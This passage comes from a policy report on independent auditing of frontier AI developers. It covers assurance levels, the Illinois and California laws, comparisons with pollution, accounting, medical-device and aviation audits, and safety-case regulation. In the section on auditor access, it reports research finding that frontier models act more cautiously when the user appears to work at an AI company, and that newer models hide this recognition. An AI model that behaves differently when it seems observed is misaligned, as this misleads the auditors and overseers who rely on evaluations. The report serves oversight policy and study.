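A company-wide audit is expensive, and its conclusion may be too general for a hospital that only wants to know about Model M. But a regulator worried about internal use can't rely on product audits alone, since the most dangerous system may be one the company hasn't released as a product.

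### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At each higher level, the auditor sees more, covers more of the company, and takes less on trust.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access and scope | Reliance on the company's word | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
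| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | One system, tested through queries with its filters on and off; a few internal documents | Heavy | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | One or more systems, with partial access to their internals; logs, decision records and staff across the company | Moderate: the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but assumes no active deception | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
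| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Full access to every model, and authority to examine any decision or person | Low: the auditor checks everything material but assumes the monitoring works | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Almost none | Possibly late 2027 |

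After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might conclude that there was no evidence that Model M can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. Such an audit would catch glaring faults but miss abilities that only sophisticated elicitation reveals. It would probably also miss the engineer's note, since the auditor sees few internal documents. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call this an audit.

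An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, interviews staff in several departments, and checks that the model on sale is the one the company tested. This auditor would have a fair chance of finding the note, because audits at this level should detect companies that report only favourable results. Such audits are still unlikely to uncover a sophisticated fraud or a secret training run. Volkswagen might well have passed one, since its cars performed as described whenever anyone repeated the laboratory test.

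At AAL-3, the auditors stay for years, watch major decisions as the company makes them, and are paid by someone other than the company. AAL-4 borrows from arms treaty verification and is meant for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can, such as two rival governments that have agreed to common limits on AI.

Brundage and colleagues would require at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. The two higher levels were not yet feasible when they wrote, and the dates they give for those levels assume that heavy investment would begin soon. They describe their cost figures as very uncertain.

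The levels grade auditors' confidence in their findings, so a company could receive a damning report at AAL-3. A customer who saw "Audited to AAL-2" on a product would know how thorough the audit was, but would still have to read the report to learn what the auditor found.

### What Illinois requires

On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal compliance controls.

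The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed the state Senate, provides for a compliance audit. It requires a developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets its danger thresholds, but the Act doesn't set any thresholds itself, and its section on frameworks doesn't assign anyone to approve the developer's. Model M's developer could write its one-attempt rule into the framework and receive a clean audit report every year.

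The audit might not cover the hospital attack. The Act addresses catastrophic risk, which the Senate's version defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a novice tells Model M to attack a hospital and then barely follows what it does, lawyers could disagree about whether that is meaningful oversight.

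The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the Act, the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the people who took part. The lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

### What California requires

Two California laws of 9 September 2026 govern who may audit AI systems, but neither requires a developer to have its systems audited.

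The first law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. They may not review their own work or have an interest in the client that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. Their reports must state what they could not assess, including any material gaps in their access, which would make it harder to present limited testing, such as three weeks of queries, as a full inspection. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules automatically satisfy the law's requirements on independence and report contents.

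The second law adds a voluntary credential, *independent verification organisation*, for auditors that demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. The state can develop grounds for withdrawing the credential, such as conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

Developers have some reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the developer's audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Lawyers writing on Mondaq (2026) think courts may count an audit in a company's favour, although they call the exact meaning unclear. A report listing faults the company never repaired could equally help the person suing.

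Nine days later, the governor brought the timetable forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The credential's criteria are now due by 1 May 2027 instead of January 2028, and the registry by 1 December 2027 instead of January 2029. The governor also asked for recommendations by November 2026 on stronger duties, such as placing auditors inside large developers.

### What the companies have promised

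Anthropic had already proposed something similar. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 12 September that outside evaluators working inside the company would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the offer.

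On 29 September the two companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that President Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

If the companies keep these promises, the embedded evaluators may see far more than an Illinois auditor will. But a company can withdraw a promise. Eleven days before Amodei proposed the evaluators, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI.

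### New York City's audit law in practice

Neither the Illinois audits nor California's registry has begun, so the best available record comes from a much narrower law, New York City's Local Law 144. The city has enforced it since July 2023. It requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them independently audited each year for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify applicants.

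For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for these documents. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does, so an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or has ignored the law.

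Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. Each ratio is a tool's selection rate for one group divided by its highest selection rate for any group, and American employment lawyers often treat a figure below 0.8 as a warning sign. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse figures may also have stopped using their tools or decided that the law didn't apply to them.

The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible department relied mainly on complaints. The department had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

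Illinois should avoid part of this problem. A company will find it harder to dispute its revenue or how much computation it used than to argue that a hiring tool played only a small part in a decision. Few enough companies qualify that the attorney general can check whether each has published a report, but the office's staff will still have to read the reports and question the suspicious ones.

### Are there criteria to audit against?

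The Illinois law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards. These cover how to plan an audit, gather evidence and document it, but not how many attempts a hacking test should allow or how long a safeguard should withstand attack. Illinois avoids the need for such technical thresholds by allowing the developer's own framework to serve as the criterion. California requires auditors to use widely recognised standards where appropriate ones are available.

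An earlier version of California's SB 813 went further. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have had a state commission write minimum standards for compliance and advanced standards for safety. The final law omits both sets and instead tells the agency to consider existing standards when it decides who qualifies for the credential.

Critics fear that auditors will only certify paperwork. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan worries that companies may test their models only to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements could prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology sees a drawback to legal requirements, which is that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to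 satisfy a law. Both are probably right, so it matters a great deal what minimum the law sets. A reluctant company would run ten attempts per exercise if the law required them, but would only write a plan if that were enough to comply.

One reply is that standards usually develop after people start doing the work. Two founders of an AI assurance company argue this in The Korea Times, citing Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical equipment. They have a commercial interest in the argument, but the history partly supports them. The laboratory could set fire to an appliance and observe the result, and insurers had many real fires to learn from, whereas auditors of frontier models have few disasters to compare their test results with.

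### Who is competent to sign?

Illinois requires only that auditors have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. There is no licence, examination or disciplinary board. The Korea Times article argues that neither accounting firms nor specialist evaluators are quite ready to do these audits. Accounting firms know how to check a company against a framework but have yet to incorporate expertise in frontier models into their methods. Specialist evaluators know the models, but they don't usually certify compliance, only test systems, and many have research relationships with the companies they would audit. The article treats these relationships as forbidden, but the law bars a financial interest, so an unpaid research partnership might be allowed.

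An audit also takes a wide range of skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. Few organisations could assemble such a team for a frontier developer.

Brundage and colleagues propose letting a lead auditor hire specialists in fields such as biosafety and computer security, and accrediting auditors in tiers by capability. California's two laws move in this direction. The state's registry mostly shows the public who an auditor is and what methods it claims to use, and California explicitly declines to endorse anyone listed. The voluntary credential is closer to real accreditation, but the Illinois law does not require developers to choose an auditor that holds it.

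### Is the access deep enough?

The Senate's version of the Illinois law gives auditors all the materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted copies of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to read documents on its premises. This access may be enough to check whether the developer followed its plan. The text doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the model itself, and a substantive audit would need both. Chiodo says auditors most need access to people, because even a million documents can be useless.

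Embedded evaluators would have that access, but they might become too friendly with the staff. Chiodo describes auditors who have a desk and a badge, go to Friday drinks, and then find it hard to criticise people they like. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators would help, although each new group would have to learn how the company works.

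The model may also recognise the auditor. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that frontier models behave differently when the task stays the same and only the user's apparent identity changes. The models tended to answer more cautiously, and to reason longer and more critically, when the user seemed to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which will make the behaviour harder for auditors to spot.

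An evaluator who uses an employee's account may therefore see more of the company's documents and a model that behaves slightly better. Evaluators can guard against this by repeating some tests from ordinary customer accounts. Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behavior when it has no cues that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples won't reveal new problems before they occur.

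### Who pays, and who gets invited back

Both states allow the developer to pay the auditor but forbid any payment that depends on the result. The auditor still has a strong incentive to be lenient, because the developer can replace it. Suppose an auditor charges Model M's developer $1 million a year and expects to keep the contract for ten years. A harsh first report doesn't affect that year's fee, but if the developer then hires someone else, the auditor loses $9 million in future fees.

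Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this with the bond market before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Older industries have tested whether such changes improve audits.

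The prospect of a job with the client can influence an auditor as much as fees can. California bars people from auditing work for which they had material responsibility as the client's employees in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from joining a client within 12 months of completing an audit, but the final law only stops them from seeking or accepting a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer next year therefore still has a reason to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, which makes sense, although long bans would keep some of the few qualified people out of auditing.

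More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for other protections. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and several groups to get the same access as the company's own safety staff. An auditor who stayed silent about an obvious fault would then risk embarrassment when another group reported it.

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that inspects accounting firms. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could repeat a sample of audits and compare the results. It would be good at catching an auditor who never opened the logs, but would have more trouble with one who examined everything but judged too generously, unless its criteria were better than the auditor's.

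### What happens after a bad report?

Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit rule covers only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine could be at most about 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, an AAL-2 audit might cost a developer as much as the fine it would risk by skipping one.

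Annual audits are also poorly timed, because one may take place months after a release, when customers may have moved on to another model. In the Senate's version, the developer can redact even the report that the attorney general requests. California's registry law requires the auditor to give the report to the client but doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Publicity may achieve more than the fines, because a signed statement that a company broke its own safety plan would interest customers, insurers and anyone preparing a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments make audits a condition of buying AI. They also want an opinion to lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold, so Model M's developer would lose its clean report on the day it relaxed a filter. Any major release or serious incident would also require a new review.

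If Illinois banned the release of any model without a favourable audit opinion, while developers still chose and paid their auditors, developers with billions of dollars at stake would have a stronger incentive to hire lenient ones. Critics already worry about this incentive. Banks that stage attacks on their own systems have less reason to hire weak testers because those tests have no pass mark.

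## What audits achieved in accounting, pollution control, medical devices and aircraft

For years, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, just as Model M's developer would choose and pay its auditor in Illinois. In 2009 four economists and the state's pollution regulator randomly selected about half of the eligible plants in two industrial regions and changed this arrangement for them. Their experiment is probably the best evidence on how an auditor's incentives affect its reports, because the plants that kept the old system show what would have happened without the change. The evidence from accounting, medical devices and aircraft is weaker because it comes mostly from scandals and the reforms that followed.

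### The experiment in Gujarat

The old system was strict on paper. Gujarat's High Court set it up in 1996, and it required heavily polluting plants to submit an audit every year. An auditor visited in three different seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and reported the readings to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

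But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants. For 233 of them, the rules changed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
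2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, not from the plant.
3. Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

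Near the end, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors at these plants had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of readings as just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, they had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

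The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they audited a plant under the new rules. The drop was therefore not simply due to better auditors replacing worse ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The difference came mainly from cleaner wastewater at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for readings less than 1.5 times the limit, but usually did so for readings more than ten times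 the limit.

The size of the reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they did not randomise its timing. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

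India has since adopted national rules that assign registered environmental auditors to their clients at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

### Why rechecking and payment belong together

The auditor in the earlier example would lose $9 million in future fees by giving Model M's developer a harsh report. If the regulator repeats one audit in five and detects every false report among those, a lenient report still pays unless the auditor expects to lose more than $45 million if caught, because 0.2 × $45 million = $9 million. If someone other than the developer assigns and pays the auditor, a harsh report costs the auditor nothing, and a much smaller penalty is enough to deter false reports. But without any rechecking, an assigned auditor could collect the fee and make up the results.

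A regulator that reran a random sample of an AI auditor's tests would probably catch invented scores, but it probably wouldn't catch exercises that poorly predicted attacks on hospitals. Gujarat's engineers had an easier job because they measured the pollution itself.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001 after publishing accounts that hid debts and overstated profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, slightly more than half of it for work other than the audit.

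The most convincing explanation for Andersen's failure is that Enron paid the firm, and familiarity between the two made the problem worse. Andersen had the expertise it needed. One of its own accounting specialists objected to some of Enron's methods, but colleagues overruled him, and the firm removed him from Enron matters after Enron complained. Enron did conceal some information, but access was not the main problem. Andersen's auditors worked in Enron's building, and several of their former colleagues had taken jobs with the company.

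A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and most of its staff. Andersen risked its reputation for Enron, perhaps because the partners who served Enron gained directly from the fees it paid while the whole firm bore the risk. The case is evidence against the argument, which economists sometimes make, that an auditor's reputation is too valuable to risk for one client.

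Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of the company's managers, and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. But the company still pays the auditor and can keep the same firm indefinitely. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, testified in favour of requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the requirement. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform enacted in any country that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

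### What the accounting board's inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and a few at random, then review parts of each. The figure that attracts the most attention is the share of audits with a *Part I.A deficiency*, meaning the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it.

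The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports such deficiencies in 3 of 64 audits. In one, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that a consumer goods company used to record revenue in some of its business units. A deficiency shows that the auditor did too little work, but usually doesn't show whether the accounts are wrong. Inspectors often can't tell, because they see the auditor's papers and the company's public disclosures but have no direct access to its books or managers.

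Likewise, an inspection of Model M's auditor would count it as a deficiency if the auditor had accepted the developer's figure of 230 hours of red-teaming without looking at any time records, even if the figure was correct.

A clean inspection does not prove that the accounts are right either. Inspectors read only parts of an audit, and their selection is not a representative sample of the firm's work. They chose only 12 of the 64 Deloitte audits they inspected at random. None of the 12 had a Part I.A deficiency, but at 95% confidence the true deficiency rate could still be as high as 22%, even if the inspectors missed nothing.

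The rates for the four largest firms, the Big Four, have changed a lot. The first two figures below come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, and the latest comes from Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
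| Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Auditors may have improved, or inspectors may have become more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that leniency is more likely. Under the second Trump administration, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members and cut its budget and staff. The essay describes the latest drop in findings as implausibly steep and says the board or the SEC may have removed findings at the firms' request, though it labels this speculation.

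The 2020 figure weakens the argument a little, because 8% is less surprising when the rate was already 12% five years earlier. Inspectors also remained critical elsewhere. Flook reports rates of 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, the next two firms, and Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of the brokerage audits inspected in 2025. But a board that wanted to spare only the most influential firms would produce the same pattern. Outsiders can't settle the question, because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections confidential.

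Inspection results are hard to interpret in other countries too. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that regulators around the world found problems in 47% of inspected audits in 2014, 26% in 2022 and 35% in 2025.

Firms can also cheat on inspections. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges that included altering past audit work after obtaining confidential lists of the audits that PCAOB inspectors planned to review. Some of the information came from former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired. Gujarat's rechecks would have been of little use if auditors had known which plants the engineers would visit.

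### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. EU law required PIP to have its products assessed by a *notified body*, an organisation that a national government has authorised to approve medical devices. PIP chose and paid the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, which examined PIP's design documents and quality system and inspected the company regularly.

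TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French officials discovered the fraud when they inspected the factory in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

A German patient sued TÜV, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the wrong silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left compensation to national law. German courts rejected the patient's claim, while a Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV maintained that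 PIP had deceived it too.

The audits failed mainly because their scope was too narrow and PIP could control TÜV's access. TÜV checked documents and procedures, which could be in order while workers filled implants with a different material from the one documented. The fee may have made TÜV less inclined to look further, but the rules did not generally require any inspector, paid or unpaid, to do so.

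The EU adopted a stricter medical device regulation in 2017, and most of it took effect in 2021. Notified bodies must now make a surprise visit to makers of higher-risk devices at least once every five years and test samples of their products. Manufacturers still choose and pay the notified bodies. The system also ran short of capacity, and in 2023 the EU gave many existing devices several more years to obtain new certificates. Lawmakers who demand deeper AI audits before there are enough competent auditors can expect similar delays.

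An auditor who makes a surprise visit to an AI developer's office would also have to test the version of the model that customers buy, just as inspectors now test finished implants. The visit alone would not show whether that version is the one the auditor examined.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do some of its certification work. Congress has never given it enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX.

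Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a flight-control program called MCAS relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. During development, Boeing had extended MCAS to work at low speeds and given it more power over the aircraft. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know this. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. International reviewers also found that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

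The FAA's main problem was access to information. It could legally demand almost anything, but its staff could not ask about a change they had never heard of. Conflicts of interest made this worse, because the employees who did the FAA's checks depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers. Boeing had plenty of expertise, but the FAA had delegated so much of the work to it that the agency could not easily tell when Boeing was wrong.

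The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer, so the crashes do not show that delegation always fails. In 2020 Congress kept the system but strengthened the FAA's control over it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, managers who interfere with those employees face penalties, and manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems.

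AI regulators will have to delegate some testing for the same reasons. They would need to know immediately about any late change to a model, such as the addition of a new tool.

### Airlines and nuclear operators

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade group, introduced a common safety audit called IOSA in 2003. Specialist auditors check areas such as how an airline flies, maintains and dispatches its aircraft. IATA's members must pass the audit, and many airlines rely on it when deciding whether to sell seats on another company's flights. The audited airline normally pays for it, but its partners have good reason to want an accurate result because their own passengers may be on board.

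IATA reports that audited airlines have fewer accidents per flight than others, but factors other than the audit may explain some or all of the difference. Airlines that pass tend to be richer, and many are based in countries with strong regulators. Suppose such airlines have one accident per million flights, all others have three, and the audit makes no difference. If the first group makes up 80% of audited flights and 20% of unaudited ones, audited flights will have 1.4 accidents per million and unaudited ones 2.6. The audit would appear to cut the accident rate by almost half.

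The audit also has a limited scope. Ethiopian Airlines, which operated the second 737 MAX that crashed, had to pass the audit as a member of IATA. The auditors were checking how the airline operated, so nobody expected them to find a fault in Boeing's software.

American nuclear operators had started inspecting one another much earlier, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its review teams include experienced staff from other plants, who can recognise poor practice that an outsider might miss. The institute grades each plant and shares the grades with the heads of the other operating companies, but not with the public. These executives care about the grades because a serious accident at one plant could lead the government to close the others.

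Over the next two decades, American reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns and exposed their workers to much less radiation. Every operator belongs to the institute, so better operators choosing to join can't explain the improvement, but there is also no comparison group. Peer review probably helped, but nobody can say how much, because the government also tightened its own rules during the same period and operators made more money when their reactors ran without interruption.

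The institute sometimes needed help from the regulator. It had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the institute's criticism helped to force out the company's leaders only after that.

Peer review would be harder to arrange among AI developers. Most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate regions and lost little by sharing their methods. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and an engineer who reviewed a rival's model could learn trade secrets.

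### When a government should do the audit itself

Stein and colleagues compare nine industries and divide every audit into three jobs: developing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and officials oversee the auditors. There are too many kinds of device for officials to test them all, and the possible harm is relatively low.

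They use these cases to derive a procedure for deciding who should audit. When an audit is critical, for instance because the risks are severe or the information is sensitive, the government should use its own staff or appoint independent experts. Otherwise it can consider who would do the work most efficiently. A company should choose its own auditor only when the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.

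For AI, they would let private firms check a company's governance and most of its security, and run standard tests through the interface customers use. Officials or experts appointed by them would test for the most dangerous capabilities and run any tests that need access to a model's internal workings. In a country the size of the United States, this might take hundreds of public employees, many of them technical specialists.

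The procedure fits the PIP case well, since the harm was severe and the manufacturer chose the private body that did the checking. It fits the 737 MAX less well. Aviation is one of the most publicly controlled industries in the comparison, yet officials missed the most important change because they depended on Boeing to tell them about it. Gujarat's approach may be a useful compromise, in which private auditors do the work but a public body assigns them and rechecks their results.

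Stein and colleagues also found that public bodies in several industries learned from continued access to information, wrote better guidelines, and gradually handed audits to private firms. This order seems sensible for AI too, because officials who have never tested a frontier model will struggle to tell whether a private auditor has tested one properly.

### How close AI comes to the successful cases

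An audit can work even when the audited company pays for it. Airlines pay for IOSA audits, and nuclear operators fund their own institute. But in both industries, other companies suffer if an auditor misses a problem, and they can put pressure on whoever caused it. AI developers share some of this interest, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. But a developer can also gain customers when a rival's release is delayed, so regulators should not count on companies to police one another. Paying auditors centrally, which Anthropic reportedly supports, would bring AI closer to the system that worked in Gujarat.

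AI auditors still have poor access. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most outside assessments relied on public information and public products. Developers who shared more usually did so under individually negotiated contracts, and they could strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Illinois's audit law and the companies' promises to admit embedded evaluators should help, but TÜV also had regular access to PIP and still missed the fraud. AI auditors need to choose what they look at, without giving the company time to prepare.

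Someone also has to act on an audit's findings. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity, while plants just over the pollution limit faced milder penalties and changed little. Illinois's fines are small compared with a frontier developer's revenue, so honest reports may change companies' behavior less there than they did in Gujarat.

AI auditing lags furthest behind these fields in checking auditors' conclusions against reality. Engineers can retest wastewater, and a laboratory can cut open an implant. A regulator can repeat Model M's tests, but it has no direct way to measure how likely the model is to help someone disable a hospital. It can start by rerunning a random fifth of each auditor's tests and publishing how often the results differ.

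## Regulation by safety case

Model M's developer could pass a compliance audit without explaining why its safety plan allowed only one attempt at each hacking exercise. Under safety-case regulation, the developer must explain this in writing before it sells the model. It must argue that Model M is acceptably safe, support each step of the argument with evidence, and persuade a regulator who assumes the model is unsafe.

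### Who has to prove what

Nobody has tested whether the repairs to Model M withstand reworded attacks. This gap would help the developer if the regulator had to prove that the model is dangerous, but under a safety case it is a reason to refuse approval. The regulator doesn't need its own red team to see that a step in the argument lacks evidence.

The developer must also do more than show that it followed its own rules. Buhl and colleagues distinguish a safety framework, which is a company's general policy, from a safety case, which concerns one system. In a safety case, the developer can cite the framework but must also justify it, for example by explaining why a model below a certain score is safe enough to sell.

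They describe a process with three stages. The developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and someone with authority, such as the company's board or a regulator, decides. A regulator can both review the case and decide.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the monitoring system flags an attack within an hour". *Evidence* is a test result, a record or an analysis. An *argument* is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim, and people often leave it out because it seems obvious. Suppose the developer staged 300 attacks and the monitoring system flagged them all. This supports the claim only if staged attacks resemble real ones, which the developer has to argue.

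Engineers often draw the whole structure as a diagram. In *Goal Structuring Notation*, or GSN, rectangles hold the claims, called goals, parallelograms hold the strategies for dividing a goal into smaller ones, and circles hold the solutions, which are references to the evidence. Other shapes record context and assumptions. A reviewer can trace the top claim down to the test reports, or pick a doubtful report and see which claims depend on it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

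A tidy diagram can still contain poor reasoning. The same paper criticises a published AI example in which evidence is placed directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

A *defeater* is a reason that, if true, would invalidate a step in the argument. For example, the claim about monitoring would be false if the system had missed a customer's attack last month. The evidence would be wrong if a software fault had stopped 40 of the 300 staged attacks from running. The evidence could also be correct but irrelevant, if the staged attacks were much cruder than a real criminal's.

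The developer lists the defeaters it can think of and answers each one or leaves it open. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this for an example case, recording which part of the case each defeater threatens, how serious it is, and whether anyone has resolved it. A reviewer can look at the open defeaters first, though an open defeater doesn't mean that the case will fail.

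### Keeping the case current

In safety-critical industries, engineers maintain the safety case from the first design onwards using a *hazard log*, a running list of dangers and what people are doing about each one.

Buhl and colleagues show how an AI developer could set an expiry condition for a safety case in advance. Their example case leaves a margin for a stated amount of further training and for the gains they expect from a year of better prompts and scaffolding. Once the model has used up that margin, the developer must write a new case. For Model M, the developer would also have to reopen the case if it relaxed a filter or if someone posted a new way to get around the model's refusals.

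### How safe is safe enough?

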